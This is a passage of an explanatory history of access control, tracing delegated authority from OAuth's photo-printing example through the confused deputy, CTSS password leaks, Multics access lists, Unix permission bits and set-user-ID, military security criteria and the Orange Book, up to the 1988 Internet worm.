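# Whether access-control standards came before or after major incidents: Unix, OAuth, mobile apps, cloud services and AI agents

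## What delegated authority is, and how to tell which came first

Access control is the set of rules and mechanisms that decide which user or program may do what to which resource. It starts to matter when several people share a computer, or when someone asks a program to act on their files, money or messages. Since the 1960s, the designers of each computing platform have had to decide how much of a person's authority such a program gets. Unix has file permissions, websites have the OAuth protocol, phones have permission prompts, and cloud providers have identity and access management (IAM) systems, which handle accounts and permissions. The newest case is the AI agent, which is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, often with a user's access.

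Whether access-control rules came before or after major incidents depends a good deal on what counts as a rule and what counts as a major incident.

### A printing service and someone else's photos

*The OAuth 1.0 Protocol* (Hammer-Lahav, 2010) gives an example. Jane has put private holiday photos on a photo-sharing site and wants a different website to print one. The printing site can't fetch the photo without proof that Jane agrees. The crude solution is for Jane to give the printing site her username and password.

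Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, lists the problems with giving the printing site Jane's password. The site has to store the password, typically in readable form. It gets access to her whole account with no time limit, when it needed only one photo. Jane can't revoke that access without changing her password, which also cuts off every other service she gave it to. And anyone who breaks into the printing site gets the password and everything it protects.

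Jane wants to give the printer delegated authority, which is permission for one party to act on another's behalf, ideally limited in scope and time and open to withdrawal. Delegated authority depends on two older ideas, authentication and authorization. Authentication means establishing who or what is making a request, as the photo site does when it checks Jane's password. Authorization means deciding what an authenticated party may do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) used the example of an airline to separate questions like these. The airline's computer identifies two kinds of agent and gives them different powers. A reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent may also print the full passenger list for his flights.

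A credential is anything that proves the right to make a request, such as a password, key or token. A token is a credential that a service issues to a program in place of the user's password. Its scope is the named set of actions or data it covers. Under OAuth, the photo site gives the printing site a token, which Jane can later revoke without changing her password.

Many terms in this field have no single consistent definition, according to the *Glossary* of NIST, the US government's standards institute. The *Glossary* defines "credential" more narrowly than everyday usage does, as a record that ties an identity to something the account holder controls, such as a password or a security device.

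*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 extension to OAuth by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, separates delegation from impersonation. The distinction matters when somebody has to work out afterwards who did what. If a program impersonates Jane, the service it contacts cannot tell it from Jane. A program with delegated rights keeps its own identity, and everyone understands that it is acting for her. Password sharing is the crudest form of impersonation, because the photo site cannot tell the printer from its customer.

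### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job," a principle they called least privilege. Their main reason was to limit the damage a program could do. They also reasoned that if few programs hold a privilege, there are few to audit when someone misuses it. Saltzer had already written almost the same sentence in a 1973 manuscript about a time-sharing system at MIT, *Protection and Control of Information Sharing in Multics*. The two men described their design principles, including least privilege, as warnings rather than laws, so a design that breaks one deserves a careful second look.

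Least privilege concerns how much authority a program holds. A separate problem is whose authority it is using at a given moment. In 1988 Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, told a story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, and his title became the name of the problem. It went like this:

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Any user could run it and could name a file to receive debugging output.
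2. The staff wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they had the compiler record them in a file called (SYSX)STAT. To make this possible they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.
3. The same directory held (SYSX)BILL, the company's billing information.
4. A user who had come to know that name typed it in as the destination for his debugging output.
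5. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open the file. The operating system found that the compiler had its license and allowed the request. The debugging output overwrote the billing data.

The user had no right to write to that file but did so through the compiler, which had the right. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the license and the person running it, and no way to specify which to use for each file.

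The obvious patches don't work well. A ban on output to SYSX would block people with a legitimate reason to write there, and a special check for the billing file would leave every other sensitive file exposed. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, then found that some applications needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote out the conditions for a program to open a file, he needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s. He preferred to use capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that each identify a file and prove the right to use it. The user would supply a ticket for the debugging file, and the compiler would hold its own ticket for the statistics. If a user typed the name of the billing file, the compiler couldn't write to it on the basis of the name alone.

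Least privilege would have only partly solved the problem. The compiler needed to write one file, STAT, but its license covered the whole directory. A license for STAT alone would have protected the billing data, but a user could still have overwritten the statistics by naming STAT as his debugging file, as Hardy hints in an aside. Unix's set-user-ID bit, which runs a program with its owner's authority, creates the same risk.

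### Three things that people call a standard

The word "standard" covers three stages that can lie years apart.

At the first stage, somebody has built a mechanism for control into a product. If enough others adopt the practice, it becomes a de facto standard, which the Standards Portal glossary defines as well established and widely accepted without formal recognition. At the second stage, there is a specification, a shared text that different builders can follow. Formal standards belong to this stage. Under the definition that Electropedia's entry *standard* (2013) takes from the international standards bodies, a standard must be a document based on consensus and approved by a recognised body.

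A control reaches the last stage, default, when users get it without choosing it or when the platform enforces it. CISA's *Joint Guidance Security by Design and Default*, from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners abroad, describes such products as secure "out of the box". Saltzer and Schroeder trace the idea to 1965, when E. Glaser proposed that a system should refuse access unless someone has granted it. They argue that a mistake in a system that grants permissions tends to lock out someone entitled to access, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a system that lists exclusions tends to let the wrong person in, which may go unnoticed.

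So "did the standard come before or after the incident?" can have three correct answers for one platform. Even the specification stage can be hard to date. A small community of web developers finalized OAuth 1.0 in October 2007. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical specifications for the internet, published a version in April 2010 with a note that it was not on the standards track. A standards-track version followed in October 2012, but this was OAuth 2.0, which is incompatible with 1.0. An incident in 2011 would come after two of those dates and before the third. If the question is when builders first had a common text to work from, 2007 is the relevant date.

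### Five dates and the gaps between them

A comparison across platforms therefore needs five dates for each: launch, first mechanism, first major incident, shared specification and secure default. The lags between these dates show the order of events and how far apart they were. The table uses an invented platform that lets outside programs open people's front doors. It gives the time between each date and the first major incident, counting first from an incident in 2016 and then from one in 2021, in case the 2016 incident is judged too small to count.

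| Event (invented) | Year | Lag if the incident is 2016 | Lag if the incident is 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 2011 | 5 years before | 10 years before |
| First mechanism | 2012 | 4 years before | 9 years before |
| Shared specification | 2019 | 3 years after | 2 years before |
| Secure default | 2024 | 8 years after | 3 years after |

The same specification can count as coming before or after a major incident, depending on the threshold for "major". Here, a major incident means a publicly documented event in which excessive, stolen or misused access harmed many people or caused large losses. The definition sets no numbers for "many" or "large", so borderline cases will always be arguable. Requiring public documentation also favours events that somebody chose to report. Tymshare's lost billing file falls below the threshold on any reading, because one company lost one file and Hardy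 published the story about eleven years later. Yet the loss still led the company to modify its system.

The order of the dates is also biased. The first mechanism tends to come before a major incident, because an incident can't harm many people until a platform has many users. Defaults tend to come later because a default can't precede the mechanism it switches on. We would therefore expect roughly this order, with the mechanism before the incident and the default after it, even if incidents had no influence.

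### What counts as a response

For that reason, a rule's appearing after an incident is only weak evidence that the incident caused it. A rule counts as a response to an incident only if the people responsible for it gave the incident as a reason, whether in their own statements, in the changelog or in the announcement that introduced the rule.

Hardy's account clearly passes this test. He had heard of capabilities before the billing file disappeared and thought them tidy but not clearly necessary, but he writes that "This occasion convinced me that they were necessary." OAuth 1.0 does not pass, judging by its introduction, where Hammer-Lahav attributes it to web developers who wanted to solve "the common problem of enabling delegated access to protected resources" and names no breach as the motive.

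The test can err in both directions. It can miss a connection when a company announces a new control without mentioning the embarrassing breach that prompted it. It can also find a false connection when a standard's writers cite a well-known incident to win support for a rule they had long wanted. Dated drafts help with the second problem. If the text existed before the incident, the incident may have sped it up but did not inspire it.

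### Policy windows, and the case for the builders

Political scientists have a developed theory of how disasters lead to rules. In 1984 John Kingdon argued that policy-making contains three streams that run largely independently. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises them as problems competing for attention, proposed solutions, and politics, which includes the public mood and who is in power. When the streams join, a window of opportunity opens and advocates can push their proposal through. A crisis or disaster that draws attention to a problem, which Kingdon called a focusing event, can open the window.

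Thomas Birkland later defined the term more precisely. In his definition, a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, concentrates its harm on a place or a community, and becomes known to policy makers and the public at virtually the same time. Revealing the possibility of future harm is enough, so the term covers more than major incidents. A researcher's public demonstration of a hole in a phone's permissions might qualify, even if nobody had been harmed.

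The Exxon Valdez oil spill is a good example of the theory. DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, note that it broke a long deadlock in the US Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. But they also report that many disasters don't mobilise people enough to change the agenda, and that policy windows tend to open through accumulated experience and seldom through a single event. School shootings attract attention but don't often lead to new policy. Even a law passed straight after a disaster doesn't prove that anyone learned from it, since many such laws just send more money to existing programs.

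In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) calls his earlier theory incomplete at best. He argues that events can break deadlocks or speed up existing trends, but they guarantee nothing and do not create new policies by themselves. Advocates attach solutions to events, often claiming that the disaster would not have happened if someone had listened earlier. An event's importance becomes clear only in retrospect.

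All of these ideas come from the study of governments. Kingdon based his account on interviews about American health care and transport policy. A phone maker that wants a stricter default doesn't need a majority in Congress, so it may act under less pressure, or under none.

Builders may instead add controls because their customers or their own designs need them. Multics is a strong example. Saltzer writes that controlled sharing of information was a goal in the system's initial specifications and influenced every stage of its design. van Oorschot (2021), in *Operating System Security and Access Control*, describes the wider history similarly. Once several programs ran on one machine, an error in one could damage another, so designers needed a way to keep them apart, whether or not a disaster had occurred.

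If disasters drive access-control rules, new rules should cluster after incidents and name them. If builders drive them, controls should appear near launch, and the documents should describe what users are trying to do, as Hammer-Lahav's does with Jane and her photos. Some evidence will not fit either account neatly. Saltzer and Schroeder drew their principles partly from experience with deliberate break-in tests, in which users of many different systems wrote programs that accessed information the users had no right to see. Those tests revealed weaknesses before 1975 without a disaster. Both accounts could also hold for the same platform at different stages, if builders supply the mechanism early and an incident later persuades someone to turn it on for everyone.

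## Time-sharing computers and the first Unix permissions

In the 1950s a computer ran one job at a time. Programmers at MIT handed in their jobs on decks of punched cards. If a typing mistake aborted a job, the programmer might wait hours to try again. These computers needed few rules about access, because programs that never ran together couldn't interfere with each other, and nobody kept files on the machine for anyone else to read.

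Fernando Corbató's group at MIT first demonstrated the Compatible Time-Sharing System (CTSS) in November 1961, and it came into wide use in 1963. CTSS gave each person at a terminal repeated brief turns on the processor, so several people could work at once. It also gave them permanent storage on a shared disk. Corbató recalls in his 1991 Turing Award lecture, *On Building Systems That Will Fail*, that his group suddenly had to deal with privacy, protection and backup.

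Time-sharing computers first had to keep running programs apart. *The IBM 7094 and CTSS* (Van Vleck, 2025) describes how modified hardware did this. The program that controlled the machine, called the supervisor, ran in one bank of memory, and users' programs ran in another. If a user's program tried to operate a disk directly or switch memory banks, the processor stopped it and handed control to the supervisor.

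Files were harder, because people wanted to share them. Tom Van Vleck, who worked on CTSS, calls the importance of shared online files the project's biggest discovery. The designers had expected people to share processor time and memory, but a community formed that also used each other's data, so they needed a way to control who could use which files.

### Two leaks of the CTSS password file

CTSS identified its users by password and kept all the passwords in one readable file. That file got out at least twice.

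In the first leak, Allan Scherr, a doctoral student measuring the system's performance, stole the password file. His simulations needed far more than the roughly four hours of computer time he was allowed each semester. He had measurement code inside the operating system, so he used it to reset his recorded usage to zero. The staff then removed his code and withdrew his permission to modify the system. *The Compatible Time Sharing System (1961–1973)*, a commemorative history edited by Walden and Van Vleck (2011), includes Scherr's account of how he got back in. Anyone could request a printout by submitting a punched card with an account number and a file name. Late one Friday night, he submitted a card for the password file, UACCNT.SECRET, and he collected the listing early on Saturday. The printing service was another confused deputy, because it could read the file and didn't check whether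 the person requesting it was allowed to.

Scherr dates this to the spring of 1962, but his other details point to a later year. He was one of the first graduate students at Project MAC, MIT's time-sharing laboratory, which got its funding in 1963. Peter Denning, one of two people he told about the trick, did not arrive at MIT until 1964.

The theft seems to have changed nothing, because almost nobody knew about it. Scherr gave a copy of the passwords to J. C. R. Licklider, the official whose agency funded Project MAC, in exchange for immunity. Scherr later heard that Licklider had used them to log in to the laboratory director's account and leave taunting messages. The staff found a remnant of Scherr's code, but they couldn't work out what it was for and he didn't help them. He confessed at an anniversary celebration in 1988.

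In the second leak, CTSS displayed the entire password file instead of the message of the day to everyone who logged in one afternoon. According to Corbató, only one person at a time could originally work in a directory. By then about a dozen system programmers needed the system directory, which held both the message and the password file, and they persuaded him to make an exception for it. No one noticed that the text editor always gave its temporary file the same name, so when two programmers edited at the same time, their temporary files were swapped.

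Accounts of the leak differ. Van Vleck dates it to 5 pm on a Friday in 1966 and writes that a user named Bill Mathews noticed the passwords and deliberately crashed the machine. Corbató says the passwords were displayed for 15 or 20 minutes, until a conscientious user called the administrator. Openwall, a security project that compiled a history of password storage, found sources that date the leak anywhere from the early 1960s to 1965. Corbató and Van Vleck agree that the staff then had to change everybody's password. Corbató says this took twelve hours, while Van Vleck, who did some of the work, remembers "several unplanned hours".

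This leak may have led to one-way password encryption, a lasting change in which the computer stores only a scrambled form of each password that nobody can practically unscramble. At login, the computer scrambles whatever the user types and compares the results, so a leaked file is much less useful to a thief. Van Vleck calls the leak the origin of this method. Lettieri (2023), in *Notes on "On the Security of UNIX" by D. M. Ritchie*, says that Maurice Wilkes suggested it in 1968 and that it was developed in Multics, the successor to CTSS, after the leak. Saltzer, writing about Multics in 1973, also credits Wilkes. He mentions that encryption helps if "some accident" exposes a stored password, but he doesn't name the CTSS accident. The evidence that the leak led to the change is therefore mainly Van Vleck's recollection, which is believable because he worked on both systems, though he wrote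 it down decades later.

The lesson didn't automatically carry over to Unix, either, although Ken Thompson had worked on Multics before he started Unix. In a 1978 paper quoted by Openwall, Robert Morris and Thompson wrote that the first Unix password file "contained the actual passwords of all the users".

### Access control lists in Multics

MIT, Bell Labs and General Electric began Multics together in the mid-1960s. Its designers wanted controlled sharing from the start and could learn from several years of CTSS use.

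In CTSS, each file had one set of restrictions that applied to all users. To share a file, its owner let a colleague put a link to it in the colleague's directory. Saltzer lists three defects of this scheme. The owner couldn't withdraw access without altering the colleague's directory. One person could have different rights to the same file depending on which link he used, and the mistakes this caused outweighed its usefulness. And to find out who had access to a file, someone had to search every directory.

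Multics replaced the links with an access control list, which is a list attached to each file of who may use it and how. A user's identifier had a personal name, a project and an optional private compartment, as in Jones.Inventory.a. An asterisk in the list matched anything. Suppose a file has these two entries, where r means read and w means write:

| Entry | Access |
|---|---|
| Smith.Inventory.* | none |
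| *.Inventory.* | rw |

Multics sorted specific entries ahead of general ones and applied the first that matched. Everybody on the Inventory project except Smith could therefore read and change the file. If the owner deleted an entry, the access it gave ended at once.

Besides least privilege and refusal by default, Saltzer's seven design principles include checking every access to every object and not relying on a secret design for protection. He also wanted protection to be easy to use, because people on other systems had bypassed controls that got in their way. He admits that the designers put some of the principles into words only while building the system.

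Two of the planned features dealt with delegated authority. One was a "proxy login", which would let a researcher have a friend submit a job for him without sharing a password. The researcher would name the friend in advance, and the friend would log in with his own password and then run the job under the researcher's identifier. The other was a private compartment where people could run a borrowed program they hadn't inspected, so that it couldn't touch certain of their files. In 1973 the proxy login did not yet exist and the compartments were incomplete.

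Saltzer acknowledged two serious weaknesses in Multics. First, about 400 of its 2,000 program modules ran in the most protected area, where an error in any of them might defeat the security of the whole system. At his average of 200 lines per module, that is about 80,000 lines, far too many for anyone to audit line by line. Second, ordinary users faced too many choices, and a person who got confused and granted too much access might not find out until it was too late.

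### Nine bits in place of a list

Thompson had worked on Multics at Bell Labs and was frustrated by attempts to keep so large a project under control. According to Corbató, he decided to start over with something small. Ritchie and Thompson wrote in *The UNIX Time-Sharing System* (1974) that Unix could run on hardware costing as little as $40,000, and that its main software had taken less than two person-years. The IBM 7094 that ran CTSS had cost about $3.5 million.

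By late 1973, Unix had settled on a simple protection scheme. Each file has an owner and a group, and nine yes-or-no bits record who may do what with it. Three bits set whether the owner may read, write or execute the file (run it as a program). Three more set the same permissions for members of the group, and the last three set them for everybody else.

When a program tries to open a file, Unix checks whose authority the program is running with. If that user owns the file, Unix uses only the owner's permission bits. If the user doesn't own the file but belongs to its group, Unix uses the group's bits. Otherwise it uses the bits for others. An owner who has removed his own permission to read a file can't read it, even if everyone else can, until he changes the permissions back.

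People usually write the nine bits as a string of letters, with a dash for any permission that is off. They also write them as an octal (base-eight) number, in which read counts 4, write 2 and execute 1. The string rwxr-xr-- works out like this:

| Who | Letters | Sum | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | rwx | 4 + 2 + 1 | 7 |
| Group | r-x | 4 + 0 + 1 | 5 |
| Others | r-- | 4 + 0 + 0 | 4 |

If a file's mode is 754, its owner can read, write and run it, its group can read and run it, and others can only read it. *chmod(1)*, the Unix manual's page on the command for changing permissions, uses the same notation with a leading zero, so 0400 means "read by owner".

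The letters have different meanings for a directory. Execute permission lets a user look up a file there by name, and write permission lets them create and delete files. A user with both permissions may therefore be able to delete a file that they aren't allowed to change.

Unix's nine permission bits can express much less than a Multics access control list. A file's owner can't name Smith and Jones and let Smith read the file and Jones write to it. Unix's designers considered this limit acceptable. Dennis Ritchie's patent on another part of the scheme, Ritchie (1979), *Protection of data file contents*, described lists of users as a complex bookkeeping task and noted that the most general scheme of this kind had not caught on. Doug McIlroy, who headed the department where Unix began, has a related objection, that it's hard to work out what a given set of full access control lists permits.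 Saltzer's worry about confused users suggests that these objections were more than an excuse for a simple design.

The superuser, also called root, is exempt from these restrictions and can read and write any file and change any file's owner or permissions. Ritchie and Thompson explain that somebody has to be able to back up and restore the whole disk. But Ritchie (1977), in *On the Security of UNIX*, called the idea of a superuser a "blemish on any protection scheme". In a later example from Lettieri, an administrator must run a web server as root so that it can use port 80, the standard channel for web traffic, but this also lets the server delete every file on the machine.

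### How the groups got there

Unix acquired its nine permission bits in stages. McIlroy (2019), in *Who's behind the UNIX filesystem permission*, recalls that Unix had permissions for the owner and for others from the start on the PDP-11, the small computer to which it moved in 1971. Group permissions came later, from "the ferment of daily talk in the Unix lab" about how to extend the usual protections to joint projects. He credits the final version to Thompson and Ritchie, and remarks that, in his experience, people have used groups only occasionally.

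Surviving manuals and source code support him. Toomey (2008) went through them edition by edition in *Early UNIX file permission oddity*. In November 1971, a file had separate read and write bits for its owner and for everyone else, but only one execute bit, which applied to all users. The February 1973 manual lists the same bits. Source code from August 1973 has groups, and the November 1973 manual has all nine permissions.

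Toomey was puzzled because Ritchie and Thompson's 1974 paper describes another arrangement, with three bits for the owner, three for everyone else and no groups. He guessed that Unix had gone through a short-lived intermediate stage in 1973. Ritchie's patent application, filed on 9 July 1973, fits that guess because it describes the same six bits.

The division into owner, group and others wasn't entirely new. In *Who's behind the UNIX filesystem permission implementation*, an exchange among veterans, Cole (2019) pointed to CTSS, where people who shared a "problem number" also shared a directory. Another participant recalled that TOPS-10, an operating system from the maker of the PDP-11, had three-digit protection codes for owner, project and everyone else, but he wasn't sure when they appeared. Cole thinks Thompson and Ritchie combined some of the best ideas of the day with a few of their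 own.

### Borrowing the owner's authority

Ritchie invented one of those new ideas, the set-user-ID bit. Toomey found it in the first edition of Unix, whose manual is dated 3 November 1971. The patent was granted in January 1979, five and a half years after the application.

Ritchie's example in the patent is a file that records how much computer time each person has used. People should be able to see their own records but nobody else's. Ordinary permissions can't enforce this because they apply to the whole file. Ritchie's solution lets the file's owner supply a program that runs with the owner's authority, whoever starts it. The program checks who started it and shows only that person's record.

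Changing a password works the same way. Suppose Jane wants a new one:

1. The superuser owns the password file, and nobody else may write to it. The superuser also owns the password-changing program, which has mode 4755. The 755 lets everybody run the program but only its owner alter it. The 4 in front is the set-user-ID bit.
2. Jane starts the program. Unix notices the bit and gives the program an effective user ID, the one it uses for permission checks, that matches the superuser's. It separately keeps Jane's own number as the real user ID.
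3. The program asks for her current password, uses her real ID to find her line in the file, and changes that line only.
4. When the program ends, the borrowed authority ends with it. Jane's next command runs with her own permissions.

This is an early form of delegated authority. It is limited in time, and the program's owner can withdraw it by clearing the bit. Any user can set it up for his own files without asking an administrator. Its scope is much less limited. While the program runs, Unix lets it use every file its owner can use, so only its own code confines it to Jane's line. The password program needs to change one line of one file but has power over the entire machine, which violates the principle of least privilege.

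Ordinary programs have a related problem. Ritchie's patent describes a user called Ted who runs an editor that belongs to Jim. The editor's set-user-ID bit is off, so it runs with Ted's authority and can read and change Ted's private file. Ted wants this when he is editing the file, but Unix would give the same access to a program he had borrowed and never examined. The Multics compartments were supposed to handle that case.

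According to McIlroy, Unix users adopted the set-user-ID bit instantly, to maintain the league table for a guessing game called Moo. A player's program had to update the scores without letting the player edit them. Far more sensitive uses followed. McIlroy complains that administrators let programs with the superuser's authority multiply, and remembers one system with a hundred of them.

### The mail program as a confused deputy

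In his 1977 paper, Ritchie warned about set-user-ID programs that are "not sufficiently careful of what is fed into them", and gave an old version of the mail program as an example. It ran as the superuser so that it could deliver messages even to users who had write-protected their directories. But it also read files as the superuser, so a user could mail himself another person's private file.

A second, worse trick used the mail program, which delivered messages by adding them to a file called ".mail". An attacker could create a link with that name to the password file, then mail it a line that defined a new login with the superuser's powers. The mail program had the authority to write to the password file and no way to detect that this delivery was illegitimate. The attacker could then log in as the superuser and remove the evidence. Ritchie's paper dates from June 1977, about the time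 that Tymshare's compiler overwrote its billing file in much the same way.

Ritchie doesn't report that anybody used these tricks to do harm. Lettieri checked them against the old manuals and found that the sixth-edition mail program was vulnerable to the second trick but apparently not to the first. He suspects that Ritchie had in mind an interim version that Bell Labs never officially released. The mail program in the seventh edition of Unix, from 1979, was vulnerable to neither. Discovering the bug was enough to get it fixed, without a disaster happening first.

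Other known holes lasted longer. Early Unix let any user attach their own disk to the system and applied whatever permissions were stored on it. A user could attach a disk prepared with a program that granted the superuser's powers without a password, then run it. As Lettieri points out, the lists of bugs in the first manuals included a note that only the superuser should be able to attach disks, but Ritchie was still describing the attack in 1977.

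### Open by default

Ritchie began his paper by admitting that "UNIX was not developed with security, in any realistic sense, in mind". He thought the permission scheme was nearly adequate in theory. Much of the trouble was in how people used it, and the defaults made this worse. He wrote that Unix software had been "exceedingly permissive" and that nearly every command created files that everybody could read and write.

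Users could tighten these permissions, but they generally didn't. Thompson and Ritchie (1973) told newcomers in the *UNIX Programmer's Manual* that, as "a matter of observed fact", "few UNIX users protect their files from destruction ...". Multics had been designed around the opposite default, and Thompson knew Multics well, so the loose setting wasn't due to ignorance of the alternative.

By 1977 Ritchie had described a remedy, which became generally available with the seventh edition of Unix. It was a mask, later known as umask, that removes chosen permissions from each new file. If a program creates a file with mode 666, which lets everyone read and write, a mask of 002 reduces it to 664, so that users outside the file's group can't change it. This was the standard mask, and it still let those users read the file unless its creator chose a stricter setting.

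### Five dates for Unix

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Launch | About 1969–70 on the PDP-7; February 1971 on the PDP-11 |
| First mechanism | 1971: permissions for owner and others, and the set-user-ID bit |
| First major incident | 1988, if the Internet worm of that year is taken as the first |
| Shared specification | Late 1980s: POSIX, the formal Unix standard |
| Secure default | Partial: the mask, described in 1977 and released in 1979 |

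The first mechanism came about seventeen years before the first major incident, and even the partial default came nine years before. The CTSS leaks don't change that order, because they happened on another system before Unix existed and neither clearly meets the definition of a major incident. Scherr's theft stayed private for over twenty years. The later leak exposed every user's password, but the known damage was some hours of staff work.

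The specification of Unix permissions came late. The early manuals don't count as one, because Thompson and Ritchie deliberately described how each program worked rather than how it should work.

Except for password encryption, these controls mostly solved problems that their designers had themselves. Saltzer complained that sharing on CTSS was awkward, and McIlroy traces groups to colleagues who wanted to work on the same files. The designers also faced little outside pressure. Ritchie wrote in 1977 that the Bell Labs group had "not been faced with malicious users". In February 1971 Unix was running on one PDP-11 in their laboratory, and by mid-1974 it had about 40 installations.

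## Military criteria, the 1988 Internet worm and the formal Unix standard

Unlike Bell Labs, the US armed forces could not ignore malicious users. They already had strict rules for classified documents, which a person could read only with the right clearance. Time-sharing put people with different clearances on one machine, and nobody knew whether a computer could stop them from reading documents they weren't cleared for.

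### Shared computers and military secrets

In 1967 government installations were buying more and more time-sharing systems, and a group of security administrators asked the Pentagon to act. That October the Pentagon set up a task force under Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation, a research institute. The task force wrote the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), usually called the Ware report. Its preface gives the growing purchases of time-sharing systems, not a break-in, as the reason for the study.

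Military directives at the time prohibited resource-sharing computers. A strict rule therefore existed before these computers were in general military use, and Ware's group wanted to loosen it so that people could gain experience with them. The group concluded that existing technology could protect secrets if every user had a clearance and worked at a guarded terminal, but not if the system also served people without clearances at unguarded terminals on unprotected lines.

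The report described threats in advance. A legitimate user might guess the access code to someone else's file, or a programmer might leave a "trap door", a hidden way around the controls. Ware's group wanted manufacturers to install safeguards "before the fact". Some of its members built systems themselves. Edward Glaser, who had proposed in 1965 that systems refuse access by default, chaired the technical panel, and Saltzer sat on it. But the Pentagon classified the report as Confidential, so it circulated mainly among defence agencies and contractors until a public reissue in 1979.

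In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) complained that the Ware report "did not have the impact intended". His study for the Air Force, from a panel that Glaser chaired, concentrated on the malicious user, who has a legitimate account and writes programs to take over the machine. Manufacturers had dismissed this threat as unrealistic for commercial customers, so their controls guarded only against accidents.

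The panel's remedy was a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program. It must resist tampering, run every time, and be small enough to test completely. Honeywell's commercial system GCOS fell far short because most of it ran with the hardware's memory checks suspended and it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

Anderson's evidence came from "tiger teams", groups that tried to break into systems with permission. Every attempt the panel knew of had succeeded. After one of them, the manufacturer and the customer made over 250 changes to the operating system, which took 10 to 15 person-years. A second break-in then took less than one person-week. The panel estimated that an attacker could get into an ordinary system for under $3,000. It admitted that it had no evidence yet that anyone had maliciously planted a trap door.

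The Air Force also had a financial motive for better controls, which would have saved money even without an enemy attack. It couldn't trust shared systems, so it paid for separate computers, encryption equipment and extra clearances, which the panel estimated cost about $100 million a year.

The Air Force's computing centre at the Pentagon wanted a secure shared system for users at every clearance level, and Multics was the most promising candidate. Two officers, Karger and Schell, spent 1972 and part of 1973 attacking it. *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974) reports that they found weaknesses in its hardware, software and operating procedures with fairly little effort. One of their programs repeatedly tried forbidden operations and helped to expose a hardware flaw that let an instruction skip the access check. They crashed MIT's machine twice through typing errors. They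 also planted a trap door in the library copies of a system program, then reset the files' dates to hide the change.

Karger and Schell concluded that Multics could not withstand a deliberate attack but was a much better starting point than its competitors. With improvements, it could serve a centre where everybody had at least a Secret clearance. The most important improvement was to label every file, directory and running program with its classification. In their retrospective *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) write that their suggested enhancements did enable Multics to serve in a relatively benign setting. According to Multicians, a site by Multics veterans, another break-in technique led Saltzer and a colleague to propose hardware changes that Honeywell built into later machines.

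Spies may have broken into military computers without the public hearing of it. Karger and Schell complained that managers restricted reports of even test break-ins, so a lack of published incidents is weak evidence that none occurred. Still, the reasons these three studies gave were anticipated threats, deliberate tests and the cost of working around untrusted machines.

### What the Orange Book required

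The Defense Department turned this research into criteria that buyers could use to judge computer systems. People called the document the Orange Book, after the color of its cover. FAS's *The Rainbow Books* dates the first version to 15 August 1983, and a revision became a department standard in December 1985. In the revision, the Department of Defense (1985) traced the criteria to the 1967 task force and named no attack as their cause.

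The Orange Book sorts systems into classes, each of which adds requirements to the one below it. Class D is for systems that fail to qualify for a higher class.

| Class | Main additions |
|---|---|
| C1 | Users log in and can decide who shares their files |
| C2 | Control down to a single user; a log of each person's actions; no access to data left behind by earlier users |
| B1 | Classification labels, with mandatory rules based on them |
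| B2 | A more rigorous design; administrators hold only the powers their tasks need |
| B3 | Access lists that can also name people to exclude |
| A1 | A formally verified design |

The C classes rely on discretionary control, in which a file's owner decides who may use it. This does not protect against a malicious borrowed program, such as a text editor that copies the owner's private files somewhere public.

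Mandatory control starts at B1 and takes that decision away from the owner. The system compares a file's label with the clearance of the user whose program tries to open it. The program may read the file only if the user's level is at least as high as the file's, and may write to it only if the user's level is no higher. Suppose Jane has a Secret clearance. Her programs can read Confidential files but can't write to them, because a program could copy secrets into them. Her programs can write to a Top Secret file but can't read it. Labels also carry categories, such as the name of a project, which restrict access further. A malicious text editor that Jane runs is subject to the same rules.

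Unix's permission scheme suited C1, the lowest useful class. The Department of Defense accepted "self/group/public controls" for C1, which nearly describes Unix's nine permission bits. C2 was harder to meet because a system had to be able to include or exclude a single user, and the nine bits can generally do that only if an administrator creates a suitable group. B3 required lists of named people and groups for each file, according to *DoD Standard 5200.28*, a summary of the 1985 changes. Multics had lists of this general kind in the early 1970s.

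The Orange Book's C2 class required protection from unauthorized access "either by explicit user action or by default", so a manufacturer could still leave protection off by default and rely on users to set it. Mandatory labels were stricter because users could not opt out of them.

These classes gained force through procurement. One stated purpose of the criteria was to help buyers write security requirements into contracts, and manufacturers could submit their products for a rating. The *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection*, issued by the federal committee NTISSC on 15 July 1987, went further. It made C2 the minimum for shared systems that held classified or sensitive information and whose users had different rights to it. The policy gave the executive branch and its contractors five years to comply. They could get an exception if compliance was too expensive, technically unsound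 or disruptive. According to NIST's purchasing guidance, a separate government circular told agencies to include computer security when they acquired systems.

### The Internet worm

On 2 November 1988, sixteen months after that policy, a program began copying itself between Unix computers on the Internet, which then mainly served researchers. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, had written it. His father, also called Robert Morris, had written the 1978 paper on Unix passwords with Thompson and by 1988 worked for the centre that published the Orange Book.

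The program was a worm, meaning it spread without anyone's help. It kept reinfecting the same machines until the copies used up the machines' processing time. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), an investigation by the US Congress's auditors, found that the worm reached many sites within an hour and that most had removed it after two days. The sites lost computing time and staff time, but the worm apparently did no permanent damage. GAO warned that a few changes to the program could have made it far more destructive.

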